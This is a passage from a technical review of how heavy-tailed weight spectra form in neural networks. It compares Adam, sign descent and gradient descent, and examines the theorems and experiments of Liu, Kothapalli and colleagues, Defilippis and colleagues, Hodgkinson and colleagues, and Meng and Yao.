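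After one Adam step at a step size of 1, the top overlap was close to 1. After ten steps, the right singular vectors no longer had such a dominant overlap, and the values along the diagonal, where j = k, fell off gradually in what looked like a heavy-tailed distribution.

*Mesoscopic Rectangular Spikes under Subspace Local Laws* (2026) explains that imperfect overlap is normal even for an ordinary spike and that more data does not remove it. To show that something else is happening, one would have to measure how widely the overlaps spread and compare the result with the theory. Kothapalli and colleagues leave that measurement to future work.

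A more serious problem is that the ten-step comparison uses the tenth update, not the first. It shows that that update is related to many singular vectors of the final weights, but not what happened to the original spike. The same pattern could arise if the later updates were strong in many directions.

By the rank bound, ten rank-one steps can push at most ten eigenvalues out of the bulk, even if an existing spike mixes with the bulk. The updates must therefore have been strong in many directions.

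At a step size of 1, the remainder of Adam's first update is already larger than W₀ in Frobenius norm, so it is large enough to form a tail. Its size does not establish whether later steps give that tail a power-law shape.

Kothapalli and colleagues also followed the spike in a run with plain gradient descent. They measured it becoming about ten times smaller between steps 5 and 6 and moving towards the bulk. They interpret this as the spike diffusing into the bulk, which would mean that its strength passed to other directions. But one step can shrink a singular value by at most the spectral norm of the update, so the sixth update must have been at least two-thirds as strong as the spike and must have largely cancelled it. Overshooting would have this effect.

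The tail can form while the spike remains. In the 2024 version's ten-step Adam runs at a step size of 1, the bulk had absorbed the spike with 8,000 examples. With 2,000 examples, the largest singular value was still almost ten times as large as those in the bulk, yet the Hill exponent was slightly lower than with 8,000, indicating a slightly heavier tail.

### What theory says about later steps

Existing theory does not predict the tail. Moniri and Hassani's two-step theorem gives only a bulk with several spikes, because it covers only steps whose remainder is negligible. They note that at a larger step size the remainder of the second update also becomes comparable to W₀ in spectral norm. The experiments suggest that heavy tails begin at about this scale or beyond it.

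Liu proves that Adam's update rule does not by itself spread a spike. If every gradient is a multiple of the same rank-one matrix uvᵀ, Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square are multiples of uvᵀ and its elementwise square. When ε is negligible, every update is therefore a multiple of sign(u)sign(v)ᵀ, and the weights never gain more than one spike, however long training lasts. Any spreading must come from changes in the gradient, which depend on the network and the data as well as the optimiser.

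Liu also proves that a heavy tail forms in roughly the time given by the fitted formula, but only under a strong assumption. The theorem assumes that each update pushes the largest eigenvalues towards a power law, at a rate at least proportional to Δ₁^γ · d^(−ρ), where γ and ρ are the exponents in the formula. The assumption therefore already includes both the power law and the timing, and the proof shows only that they are consistent with each other.

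To test the assumption, Liu measured how the updates were distributed over the weights' singular vectors at nine points in each of 180 runs. The measured distributions fitted much better than ones based on random directions, and the estimated pull towards a power law grew before the tail appeared. This supports the idea that the updates themselves spread out, but it doesn't show that the first spike causes this.

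### Does the tail need a first-step spike?

Kothapalli and colleagues say in their list of future work that they have established that the spike is necessary for the heavy tail. Their evidence better supports the weaker claim they make elsewhere, that the first spike "facilitates" the heavy tail, because their run at a step size of 0.01 had no spike after the first step but developed a heavy tail within a million steps.

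This run shows that the tail doesn't require a spike at step 1, but it may still require one later. The first update had a spectral norm of about 32, just below the threshold of 35. Because Adam's second step is longer than its first, the norm of the combined update would reach about 75 after two steps if the gradient kept its direction. A spike therefore probably appeared almost immediately, long before the tail.

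Liu's results seem to go further. Liu trained a simple fully connected network and a small convolutional network on 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits, using full-batch Adam for up to 40 steps. In every case, the gap Δ₁ was zero after the first step. The fully connected network still passed the test for a heavy tail at step sizes of 0.03 and 0.1, and the convolutional network passed at 0.1.

However, a gap of zero may not mean there was no spike. Liu's formula for the bulk edge assumes starting weights of unit variance, and Liu does not say whether these networks had them. Most networks start with much smaller weights. An Adam step of 0.1 could then create a spike far outside the actual bulk but below the edge calculated for unit-variance weights.

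The link between a wide first gap and an early tail does not prove that the gap causes the tail. A larger step size widens the gap, but it also enlarges every later update, including the parts that reshape the bulk. A better test would remove the leading singular component after each step, keep the step size the same, and check whether a tail still forms.

### Full-batch training of image networks

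Kothapalli and colleagues also trained two standard image-recognition networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, with full-batch Adam for ten steps at a constant step size of 0.01. They used the CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) datasets. GPU memory limited the experiment because every step had to process the whole dataset.

They show heavy-tailed histograms for three layers of VGG11 on each dataset, and for three layers of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Heavy tails can therefore appear early in noise-free training without a single-direction teacher or a two-layer network. But the evidence is more limited than for the teacher–student model, because it consists of histograms for selected layers, without exponents or a range of step sizes.

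A step size of 0.01 is also large relative to the weights in this network. A middle layer of VGG11 has a few thousand inputs per unit, and common initialisation methods give such a layer weights of about 0.01 to 0.03. One Adam step can therefore change a weight by about as much as its initial size, so a step size of 0.01 here is comparable to one between roughly 0.3 and 1 in the teacher–student model. These runs extend the finding about large Adam steps to real images, but Kothapalli and colleagues did not repeat them with plain gradient descent.

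## Does plain gradient descent produce heavy tails, or only Adam?

The two studies that directly compare the optimisers have conflicting results for plain gradient descent. Kothapalli and colleagues saw a heavy-tailed spectrum after ten full-batch steps. Liu, who took part in that study, later found no heavy tails with plain gradient descent. Both studies found them with Adam, so that result is fairly secure.

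The strongest evidence of heavy tails under gradient descent comes from runs that also rescaled the weights after every step, so it isn't strictly about plain gradient descent. The two studies also used different amounts of data and different tests for heavy tails. Nobody has checked whether either difference explains the conflict.

### Liu's comparison of optimisers

Liu completed 330 full-batch runs on the teacher–student model. The main series used Adam on networks with d = 200, 500 and 1000, with four training examples per input dimension and five random seeds. Liu chose the step sizes so that some runs would develop a tail quickly, some slowly and some not at all.

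A further comparison of 150 runs at d = 500 and d = 1000 covered Adam, AdamW, plain gradient descent and sign descent. AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, behaved almost exactly like Adam. This makes sense because shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the shape of the spectrum. No run with plain gradient descent or sign descent passed Liu's test for a heavy tail, even when a large step size had opened a gap between a spike and the bulk.

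The strength of this negative result depends on the step sizes, which Liu does not list for either optimiser. If the comparison also used five seeds per setting, 150 runs at two network sizes would cover 15 combinations of optimiser and step size, or fewer than four step sizes per optimiser. A grid that coarse could easily miss a narrow range of step sizes in which gradient descent produces a tail. Liu does not give the length of these runs either, although an example in the paper's introduction has a limit of 200 steps. Liu suitably limits the conclusion, saying that gradient descent and sign descent produce no tail "under the tested grids".

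### How long Adam takes

In Liu's fitted formula, the time Adam takes to develop a tail is proportional to Δ₁^(−0.626) · d^(0.772), where Δ₁ is the first-step gap between the spike and the bulk. Despite the large exponent on d, larger networks take only slightly longer to develop tails if the step size stays the same, because the gap grows with d. Suppose a network with d = 500 develops a tail after 50 steps. Doubling d to 1000 multiplies that time by 2^0.772 ≈ 1.71, but it also roughly doubles the gap, which multiplies the time by 2^(−0.626) ≈ 0.65, so the tail develops after about 55 steps. To keep the gap the same, we would have to cut the step size by about 29%, and the smaller steps would delay the tail to about 85 steps.

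The fit does not depend on the fastest runs, since R² rose from 0.683 to 0.728 when Liu excluded those with a step size of 1. But the fit covers only three network sizes, and Liu looked for a tail only at certain checkpoints, so the recorded onset can be later than the real one. The formula also gives an infinite delay when there is no gap after the first step, so it can't describe a run in which the spike appears later.

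Many runs with a small gap had no tail by the time training stopped, and leaving them out would make the average delay look too short. For example, three of five runs with the same settings might develop tails after 60, 90 and 150 steps, while the other two still have none when training ends at step 200. The average for the first three is 100 steps, but the average for all five must be more than 140. The error would be largest for small gaps, where the most runs are unfinished, so we would also underestimate how strongly the delay depends on the gap.

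Statisticians call such runs right-censored. Liu models the logarithm of the onset time as normally distributed, with a mean that depends on the gap and on d. A run that develops a tail at step τ contributes the probability density at τ to the likelihood, and a run that ends without one contributes the probability that its tail appears after its last step. Adding d to this model lowered the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better, from 706.62 to 628.70. That drop far exceeds the criterion's 2-point penalty for an extra parameter, so d clearly helps to predict the delay.

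The same reasoning applies to the gradient descent and sign descent runs, which show at most that no tail appeared before training stopped.

### What counts as a tail

The studies might also disagree because they recognise tails differently. One known problem is that a spike can lower the Hill exponent. Take the five eigenvalues 100, 12, 10, 9 and 8, with a cut-off of 7. The logarithms of their ratios to the cut-off are 2.66, 0.54, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.13, which add up to 3.94, so

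α = 1 + 5/3.94 ≈ 2.27.

If we replace the 100 with 13, the first logarithm falls to 0.62, the sum falls to 1.90, and α rises to 3.63. Liu's test requires a Hill exponent between 1.4 and 3.0, so the first set would pass and the second would not, although four of the five eigenvalues are the same. The spike is 72% of the first set's total, so a rule that no eigenvalue may exceed 85% of the total would not exclude that set.

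The effect is much weaker when the formula uses many eigenvalues. In the earlier example of an untrained matrix with a very large spike, the spike lowered the exponent by only 0.02 when we used the largest 500 eigenvalues, but from about 7 to about 6 when we used the largest 100. The spike didn't change whether the matrix met Liu's requirement in either case.

The number of eigenvalues used to estimate the exponent matters far more. If the estimate uses the largest half, the untrained matrix already falls within Liu's range, so this part of the test would exclude almost nothing. The exponent has to fall from about 7 to 3 if only the largest tenth are used, which takes a real change in the spectrum. Liu does not say how many eigenvalues the estimate uses. In a side experiment on digit images, Liu reports exponents as high as 6.7 for networks trained with small steps, which suggests that the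 estimate uses a small fraction of the eigenvalues, though the layer's shape also affects the exponent.

Liu's test also requires the effective rank to have risen since the stage when there was only a spike. This suits Adam, which usually creates a clear spike in its first step. It is less clear how to apply this requirement to gradient descent, whose first step may leave no spike to compare with.

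### Why the studies may disagree

The table compares the runs with gradient descent.

| | Kothapalli and colleagues, plain | Kothapalli and colleagues, rescaled weights | Liu, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (d) | 1000 | 500 | 500 and 1000 |
| Hidden units (h) | 1500 | 3000 | 750 and 1500 |
| Examples (n) | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 and 4,000 |
| Step size | 2000 | 5000 | Not stated |
| Evidence used | Histogram | Histogram and power-law fit (α = 1.58) | Four-part test |
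| Result | Tail after 10 steps | Tail after 10 steps | No tail |

The length of training is an unlikely explanation. Kothapalli and colleagues needed only ten steps, and Liu's runs were probably longer than that.

The amount of data is a better candidate, because it affects how large a step gradient descent can take before it stops converging. For d = 1000, the limit estimated earlier is about 1,800 with 2,000 examples, and the same calculation gives about 2,400 with 4,000. A step size of 2,000 is therefore slightly too large for Kothapalli and colleagues' set-up, which has 2,000 examples, but small enough for Liu's, which has 4,000. If the heavy tail depends on overshooting, gradient descent with this step size could produce one in the first study and not in the second.

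Overshooting could produce the strong later updates that a long tail requires. The network's errors at the start have a typical size of about 1.2. Because tanh is bounded, the output can't exceed about 31 in absolute value with these second-layer weights, but the errors could still become many times larger, and the gradient with them. Adam can make strong later updates without this growth because it divides out the overall size of the gradient.

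More data also raises the step size at which the first step produces a spike, from about 2,000 to about 2,400 by the earlier estimates for the first step. In Liu's set-up, gradient descent can therefore produce a spike in one step only at about the step size where it stops converging. This holds for every d because both step sizes grow in proportion to d. Liu did see gaps with gradient descent, so some of the runs probably had step sizes near this point. If any were well above it and still produced no tail, overshooting cannot be the whole explanation.

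Kothapalli and colleagues report a result that may count against the overshooting explanation. Training on 8,000 examples raises the largest step size at which gradient descent converges to about 2,900, but the fitted exponents fell once the step size reached 1,000. If lower exponents meant heavier tails, tails would begin to form at step sizes well below the convergence limit. But they also report that the position of the spike affects the Kolmogorov–Smirnov exponent, so the fall might reflect a growing spike.

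In Wang and colleagues' experiments, gradient descent with small constant step sizes left the weight spectrum unchanged. Together with Liu's runs, this suggests that plain gradient descent needs large steps to produce a heavy tail, if it can produce one at all.

Rescaling the weights probably makes a tail easier to produce. For Gaussian inputs, the signals entering the hidden units have average variance ‖W‖_F²/(hd), and rescaling W to a Frobenius norm of √(hd) keeps this at 1. Without rescaling, a few large steps can push many units into the flat part of tanh, where their gradients almost vanish. Plain gradient descent then nearly stops moving those units' weights, while Adam can keep moving them because it scales up small gradients.

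The experiments are consistent with this. When Kothapalli and colleagues ran gradient descent for 64 steps at a step size of 2000, rescaling gave a heavy-tailed spectrum with a wider range than the one without rescaling. They had already found in 2024 that rescaling also widens the spectrum after ten Adam steps. Liu does not mention rescaling, and the rescaled runs also had a different network shape and a larger step size, so we can't tell how much of their very heavy tail came from the rescaling.

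The simplest explanation is that the studies set different standards. Kothapalli and colleagues judged the plain gradient descent spectrum heavy-tailed from its histogram, and described its tail as lighter than Adam's. Such a spectrum might fail Liu's four-part test. The code for the earlier study is public and the run takes only ten steps, so applying the test to it would take little effort. Repeating the run with 4,000 examples would also help.

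### What the update rules can do by themselves

Liu's rank-one result, described earlier, shows that Adam's update rule does not automatically create a heavy tail. If every gradient is a multiple of the same rank-one matrix, the weights gain at most one spike. The same is true of gradient descent and sign descent, so this case doesn't distinguish between the three.

A gradient with two directions is enough to separate them. Let

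G = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ,

where all four vectors have independent standard Gaussian entries. Gradient descent adds a multiple of G, which has rank two, so a single step can create at most two spikes at any step size.

Sign descent adds a multiple of sign(G), which is very different. We can picture each row i as the point (u₁ᵢ, u₂ᵢ) in a plane and each column j as the point (v₁ⱼ, v₂ⱼ). The entry Gᵢⱼ is the dot product of the two points, so it is positive when the angle between them is less than 90° and negative when it is more. As a function of that angle, sign(G) is a square wave, which is a sum of cosine waves with frequencies 1, 3, 5 and so on and amplitudes proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on. Each wave contributes two singular values to the matrix, of size

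(2/π) · √(hd) / m, for m = 1, 3, 5, …

For a 1500 × 1000 matrix, these are about 780, 260, 156 and so on, each appearing twice. At a step size of 1, 22 of them exceed the spike threshold of 35. Their squares follow a power law with α = 1.5.

Taking the signs of a gradient with only two directions can therefore produce a short power-law tail in one step, without gradient noise or a power law in the data. This example is idealised because the two directions are equally strong. In the teacher–student model, one direction dominates the first gradient, and about 69% of the squared size of Adam's first update stays in a single direction. Still, the rank-one case is a poor guide to what happens once the gradient becomes more complicated.

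This makes Liu's result for sign descent surprising. If taking signs were all that mattered, sign descent should produce heavy tails about as easily as Adam.

### A theorem for Adam

Liu (2026), in *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset*, tries to derive the tail from Adam's update rule. The theorem is about a version of the teacher–student model with unlimited data and second-layer weights of +1 or −1. It concludes that the top of the spectrum approaches a power law in a number of steps proportional to

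Δ₁^(−γ) · d^ρ · log(Ψ₀/ε),

where Ψ₀ measures how far the spectrum is from the power law at the start, and ε is how close it has to get. This has the same form as the fitted formula. The theorem requires all of the following:

- The activation function and teacher are smooth enough for an exact formula for the gradient to hold.
- There are far fewer hidden units than inputs, so that h/d tends to zero.
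- The gradients at successive steps are jointly Gaussian.
- Adam's division by past gradient sizes affects all the top singular directions about equally.
- After the first spike, the top of the bulk has a power-law profile.
- The part of each update that overlaps with the existing weights mostly rescales the top eigenvalues by a common factor.
- The update is closer to the final power law than the current weights are.

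The power-law profile is the most important of these. Liu assumes that, after the first spike, a quantity xᵢ attached to the i-th direction at the top of the bulk is proportional to i^(−s), with a size that depends on powers of Δ₁ and d. The proof then raises xᵢ to some power q, which gives another power law, so the exponents γ and ρ are q times those assumed for xᵢ. The theorem therefore explains how Adam could pass a power law on to the weights, but it does not explain where the power law comes from or predict the fitted values of 0.626 and 0.772.

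The eigenvalues of an ordinary bulk with one spike do not follow this power-law profile. In a 1500 × 1000 Gaussian matrix, the tenth-largest eigenvalue of WᵀW/d is about 4.6 and the hundredth-largest is about 3.4, a drop of roughly a quarter. A power law with s = 1 would fall by a factor of ten between the same ranks. xᵢ need not be an eigenvalue, but Liu does not derive its profile from the first Adam step.

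The teacher–student experiments also fail the condition on h/d, since they use h = 1.5d or, in the rescaled runs with very heavy tails, h = 6d. Liu's bound on the relative error in the gradient's covariance is proportional to √(h/d) + h/d. This sum is about 2.7 at h/d = 1.5, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the constant in front of it is small. Reducing the sum to 0.11 for a layer with 1,000 inputs would require using only ten hidden units. WᵀW would then have at most ten nonzero eigenvalues, which is hardly enough to form a tail. More generally, at most h of the d eigenvalues can be nonzero, so as h/d tends to zero, the theorem can only describe a vanishing share of the spectrum.

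The condition on Adam's division may fail for large steps. It holds if the top singular vectors are spread evenly over the weights and are unrelated to past gradient sizes. But at a step size of 10, the first Adam update seems to split the columns of W into some that keep their initial randomness and others that get much larger, nearly random entries. The singular vectors would then concentrate on one group or the other, and the two groups have different gradients.

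Liu also checked parts of the theorem numerically. One check recovered the exponents 0.72 and 0.83 with an R² of 0.999998, a far closer fit than data from real training runs would give. Liu describes these as checks of the algebra, and they are not evidence that the theorem's conditions hold in a trained network.

The theorem also does not explain why Adam and sign descent differ. If we set both of Adam's averaging parameters, β₁ and β₂, to zero and ignore ε, Adam becomes sign descent, and the theorem's conditions do not exclude this case. Sign descent should therefore develop a tail whenever it meets those conditions. It developed none in Liu's runs, so if the runs were long enough, at least one condition must have failed. The theorem gives no reason to expect that condition to hold for Adam.

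### What Adam has that sign descent lacks

Unlike sign descent, Adam averages past gradients (momentum), tracks their sizes and, in these experiments, takes longer steps. Research on training performance suggests examining momentum first. In *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why Adam trains language models better than SGD. They increased the batch size up to the entire dataset and found that the reduction in noise helped Adam more than SGD. With large batches, Adam behaved much like sign descent with momentum. This suggests that sign descent without momentum is a poor substitute for full-batch Adam, though the finding may not carry over to spectra because they were studying how well the optimisers train.

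Momentum could matter because it mixes gradients from different steps. Suppose the gradient points almost entirely in one direction at one step and in another at the next. Without momentum, sign descent takes the signs of each gradient separately, so each step adds a rank-one matrix and the two steps create at most two spikes. With momentum, it takes the signs of a mixture of the two gradients, which can create about 22 spikes in the example above if the two directions are equally strong.

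Adam would probably show a weaker version of this effect. It divides each gradient entry by a running average of that entry's past sizes, so its updates change smoothly where the sign function would jump. In the teacher–student model, the effect may also take several steps to appear. The early gradients are nearly rank one, and the fixed second layer gives them nearly the same column vector, so their sum is also nearly rank one.

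Adam's memory of past gradient sizes makes it move different weights by different amounts. If a weight has a large gradient at the first step and one a hundredth as large from then on, Adam moves it by only about a third of the step size η at step 50, whereas sign descent still moves it by η. Sign descent may therefore add more unstructured change to weights whose gradients have become small and erratic. This would widen the bulk without creating a tail, but nobody has tested it.

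At a nominal step size of η, Adam as both experimental studies define it can move a weight by about 55η in ten steps, whereas sign descent can move it by only 10η. Comparing them at the same nominal step size therefore gives Adam a large advantage.

By this measure, sign descent at a step size of 1 is comparable to Adam at a step size of about 0.2, where Kothapalli and colleagues saw a tail begin to form by step 50. If Liu's sign descent runs used step sizes below 1 or stopped too early, step length could explain the missing tail. If they reached a step size of 1 and lasted 200 steps, momentum or the memory of past gradient sizes is a more likely explanation.

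Testing sign descent with momentum and Adam with β₁ = 0 would help to separate these explanations, but neither study included them. With β₁ = 0, Adam still uses a running average of past squared gradients, but it doesn't average the gradients themselves.

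## Can the data and the task produce heavy tails without noise?

A heavy tail could come from the task as well as from gradient noise, step size or the choice of optimiser. If a task has a few very strong directions, more of medium strength and many weak ones, a network that learns them may end up with eigenvalues in the same pattern. Theory shows that this can happen in simple networks without gradient noise. This mechanism does not explain the tails that appeared within ten steps when the teacher had only one direction.

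### Networks that square their inputs

Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, study a two-layer network whose final spectrum they can calculate. Its hidden units square their input, and every second-layer weight is fixed at 1. With d inputs and h hidden units, the output is

f(x) = (1/√h) · Σⱼ [(wⱼ·x)² − ‖wⱼ‖²] / d,

where wⱼ holds the weights of hidden unit j. The output depends on W only through the matrix S = WᵀW/√(hd), whose eigenvalues are the weight spectrum apart from a scaling factor. Two such networks that compute the same function therefore have the same spectrum, which is not true of networks with two linear layers.

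Training minimises the squared error plus a weight-decay penalty, λ times the sum of all squared weights. This penalty is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues of S. When h is at least d, finding the best S is a convex problem, so any optimiser that reaches the minimum should end with the same spectrum, with or without gradient noise.

The teacher has the same form, with a matrix S* whose i-th largest eigenvalue is √d · i^(−γ). We can call these eigenvalues the strengths of the teacher's directions. The number of strengths above x is proportional to x^(−1/γ), so their density is proportional to x^(−1−1/γ). In other words, the teacher has a tail exponent of

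α = 1 + 1/γ,

which is 2 for γ = 1 and 1.5 for γ = 2.

Defilippis and colleagues find that the trained network's spectrum is a noisy, truncated version of the teacher's. It starts from the eigenvalues of S* + δZ, where S* is the teacher's matrix, Z is a symmetric Gaussian matrix and δ reflects the label noise and the limited number of examples. Each eigenvalue is then reduced by a cut-off c, which comes from weight decay, and any negative results are set to zero. Before this subtraction, the noise alone would produce a bulk with an upper edge at 2δ. An eigenvalue s of S* leaves this bulk only if it exceeds δ, and it then appears at s + δ²/s.

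Suppose the strengths in a large matrix are 12/i (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4, 2 and so on). The table shows the eigenvalues that the network learns.

| Teacher strength | Few examples (δ = 2.5, c = 0) | Few examples, strong weight decay (δ = 2.5, c = 5) | Many examples (δ = 0.5, c = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 2.4 | In the bulk | 0 | 2.5 |
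| 2 | In the bulk | 0 | 2.1 |
| Upper edge of the bulk | 5.0 | No bulk | 1.0 |

With few examples, the spectrum is a bulk with four spikes. Strong weight decay removes the bulk but keeps the spikes. With many examples, 23 strengths exceed δ, and the teacher's power law becomes visible.

Weight decay can also lower the fitted exponent, making the tail look heavier although the teacher is the same. With δ = 0.5, the Hill formula applied to the five largest eigenvalues gives α ≈ 2.26 when c is 0 and 1.88 when c is 1, because subtracting a constant removes a larger fraction of the smaller eigenvalues.

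Learning the whole tail takes a lot of data. When weight decay is weak, the number of eigenvalues outside the bulk is about

(4n / (Δd))^(1/(2γ)),

where n is the number of examples and Δ is the variance of the label noise. For d = 1000, γ = 1 and Δ = 0.5, this gives 28 eigenvalues with 100,000 examples and 283 with 10 million. All 1,000 would need about 125 million. Defilippis and colleagues call the spectrum heavy-tailed only at that last stage, when the noise no longer forms a separate bulk. But 283 eigenvalues spread out as a power law would already count as a heavy tail under the usual definition.

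The theory is rigorous only when n grows in proportion to d² and λ stays constant. Defilippis and colleagues conjecture that the formulas hold more widely, and their simulations with up to 800 inputs closely matched them. They trained these networks with L-BFGS, an optimiser normally run on the full dataset.

Their analysis covers the minimum of the loss, not the path to it. However, Lauditi and colleagues report that a later study of quadratic networks, by Martin, Biroli and Bach, reached matching results after long training with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no gradient noise. If this agreement extends to power-law teachers, heavy tails can form without noise or large steps.

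This is compatible with the theorem of Wang and colleagues, in which small steps leave the bulk unchanged for a wide range of teachers, because their networks had a different activation function and no weight decay. Those networks fitted the data while staying close to their starting weights, which still supplied the bulk. Weight decay gradually removes whatever part of the starting weights the data do not support, so the bulk in a trained quadratic network comes from noise in the data rather than from initialisation. A power-law task therefore produces heavy tails only if the network also loses most of its initial randomness or learns changes large enough to outweigh it.

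### Tasks with many outputs

A task can also be rich because it has many outputs. In Lauditi and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a few outliers separated from an otherwise stable bulk. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset with 1,000 classes, the bulk of one ResNet18 layer shifted toward smaller values as the test loss fell, and a tail grew beyond the bulk's upper edge.

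They found the same effect, more strongly, in small language models trained on 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text. These models were between 192 and 1,536 units wide and scored about 50,000 possible next tokens. A fixed bulk with a few outliers could not describe their spectra after training.

These runs do not isolate the effect of the number of outputs, because ImageNet differs from CIFAR-10 in many other ways. The training was also noisy. The ImageNet loss fell after the network had seen about 100,000 images, less than a tenth of the dataset, so it must have been learning from minibatches.

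The better argument comes from a linear model. Lauditi and colleagues consider a network with D inputs, N hidden units, C outputs and no activation function, and they assume unlimited data. The teacher is a C × D matrix B of independent random numbers. One step of gradient descent changes the first layer to

W₁ = W₀ + (k/√C) · A B,

where A is the N × C matrix of initial second-layer weights and k sets the size of the step. The change has rank at most C, so if C grows in proportion to D, it can move a fixed share of the eigenvalues.

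The result is simplest when there are far more hidden units than inputs and outputs. W₀ᵀW₀/N is then close to the identity matrix, AᵀA/N is too, and the cross terms vanish, which leaves

W₁ᵀW₁/N ≈ I + (k²/C) · BᵀB.

For D = 1000 and k = 1, this gives the following spectra.

| Outputs | Eigenvalues that move | Where they go | Eigenvalues that stay at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | About 1,000 | 999 |
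| 100 | 100 | Between 5.7 and 18.3 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Between 1 and 5 | None |

The eigenvalues increase by the same total, about 1,000, in all three cases. With more outputs, this increase is spread over more directions and forms a new bulk instead of a single spike.

None of these spectra has a power-law tail, because a Gaussian B has no power law. But the formula shows that if the eigenvalues of BᵀB followed a power law, so would the weight spectrum after one noise-free step of plain gradient descent. Such eigenvalues are plausible for language, where word frequencies roughly follow a power law, though the random teacher in the model does not include that structure. The model also covers only one step, because later steps would create correlations between the layers that are much harder to analyse.

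### The high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur model

Hodgkinson and colleagues propose a probability distribution for the eigenvalues of trained networks in general, rather than following the training of a particular one. Three factors make the tail heavier in their model: correlations in the data, lower temperatures during training, and eigenvectors that are less random than those of an unstructured matrix.

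They assume that training selects a probability distribution over weights that minimises the average loss plus a penalty for moving away from the initial distribution. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, multiplied by a temperature. The temperature is τ for the last layer's weights and η for the features, which are the signals that reach that layer.

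This leads to a distribution for a feature matrix, which records how similar the features of each pair of training examples are. Leaving out the correlations in the data, its N eigenvalues have the joint density

p(λ₁, …, λ_N) ∝ ∏ᵢ λᵢ^(−a) e^(−b/λᵢ) · ∏_{i<j} |λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N),

where a and b are positive constants. The second product makes the eigenvalues repel each other. For a symmetric matrix with no special structure, κ equals N and the exponent is 1, so a gap half as wide between two neighbours is half as likely. With κ = 2 and N = 1000, it is only about 0.1% less likely. The eigenvalues then behave almost independently, and the spectrum loses its sharp edge.

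The parameter κ measures how free the eigenvectors are. In their conference slides, Hodgkinson and colleagues call it the key assumption that trained networks do not have uniformly random eigenvectors. For example, with 100 training examples and 10 outputs, one type of feature matrix has 1,000 rows and columns, divided into 10 × 10 blocks. Their formulas give these values:

| Structure of the matrix | κ |
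|---|---|
| None beyond symmetry | 1,000 |
| Each eigenvector combines a pattern over examples with a pattern over outputs | About 10 |
| Only the blocks on the diagonal are nonzero | About 9 |
| The same, and all blocks share their eigenvectors | About 0.1 |
| Diagonal | 0 |

In a block-diagonal matrix, for instance, eigenvalues from different blocks do not affect each other, so far fewer pairs repel.

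Hodgkinson and colleagues conclude that more structure means a smaller κ and a heavier tail. This is true only if we hold the right quantity fixed. Their formula for the tail exponent of a feature matrix simplifies to

α = a − κ,

so if a stays the same, a smaller κ makes the tail lighter. They hold a different parameter fixed, a shape parameter

g = (κ/2) / (a − κ/2 − 1).

If a = 5 and κ = 2, then g = 1/3 and α = 3. If κ falls to 1 while g stays at 1/3, a must fall to 3 and α falls to 2. If a stays at 5 instead, α rises to 4. The model therefore requires a reason for a to fall along with κ. A change in the training temperatures could be the reason, because a is proportional to τ/η for one kind of feature matrix.

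For weight matrices, the model gives a tail proportional to

x^(κ/(2g) + κ/2 − 1) · e^(−κx/(2g)).

Hodgkinson and colleagues call this an exponentially truncated power law. But for the network they trained with batches of 50 images, their fit has κ = 1.9 and g ≈ 0.33, so the tail is roughly x^2.9 · e^(−2.9x). The factor x^2.9 grows with x, so only the exponential makes the density fall. The power-law factor falls only when κ is below about 0.5, and then its exponent is less than 1. The model can match the broad shape of a trained spectrum, but it doesn't produce the power laws with exponents around 2 that researchers usually fit.

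The derivation also treats the weights as the solution of a regression on the final features, which describes a last layer, but the fits are for an earlier layer.

The "high temperature" in this model's name refers to weak repulsion between eigenvalues, not to strong gradient noise. The term comes from physics, where the same formula describes a gas of charged particles, whose repulsion matters less at higher temperatures. The model's training temperatures, τ and η, do describe a stochastic optimiser, but Hodgkinson and colleagues let both approach zero and keep only their ratio, so these temperatures don't represent the strength of gradient noise either. In their experiments, the fitted κ fell as they reduced the batch size, but the model does not predict κ from the batch size.

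They also argue that the data alone cannot produce the tails, because different architectures trained on the same data would then have the same exponent, and in practice they don't. This is a good argument against data as the only cause, but a weaker one against inheritance in general, because in quadratic networks the sample size and weight decay affect how much of the teacher's tail appears and what exponent a fit gives.

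### Harder classification tasks

Meng and Yao (2021), in *Impact of classification difficulty on the weight matrices spectra in Deep Learning*, tested the effect of task difficulty. They generated two, five or eight classes of Gaussian data and varied the distance between the class averages relative to the noise in the data. With two classes, the best possible classifier is right 69% of the time when this ratio is 1 and 99% of the time when it is 4.8.

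They trained three-layer and five-layer networks on these data. When the ratio was low, the final spectra were heavy-tailed. As the ratio rose, the tail shrank, until the spectrum was a Marchenko–Pastur bulk with about as many spikes as there were classes. Heavy tails were also more common with more classes. On real images, they appeared more often with CIFAR-10 than with MNIST. Both datasets have ten classes, so the number of classes cannot explain that difference.

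Meng and Yao trained the synthetic-data networks using SGD with momentum, a batch size of 64 and a step size of 0.01. The easy tasks show that minibatch training with these settings does not always produce a heavy tail, but the experiment does not show that difficulty produces one without gradient noise. On an easy task, the network soon classifies almost every example with confidence, so the gradients and their noise both become small. On a hard task, both stay large for longer, and the weights probably move further. Networks with eight classes also took four times as many steps as networks with two, because every class had 7,500 training examples.

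These tails are hard to explain as inherited from the data, because the synthetic tasks contain only a few class averages and unstructured noise, with no power law. In a quadratic network, fitting such noise would enlarge the bulk but leave it with a sharp edge. Meng and Yao interpret the tails on noisy data as a sign of overfitting, and those on complex images as a sign that the network is extracting useful features. If they are right, heavy tails can have at least two causes.

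### The one-direction teacher

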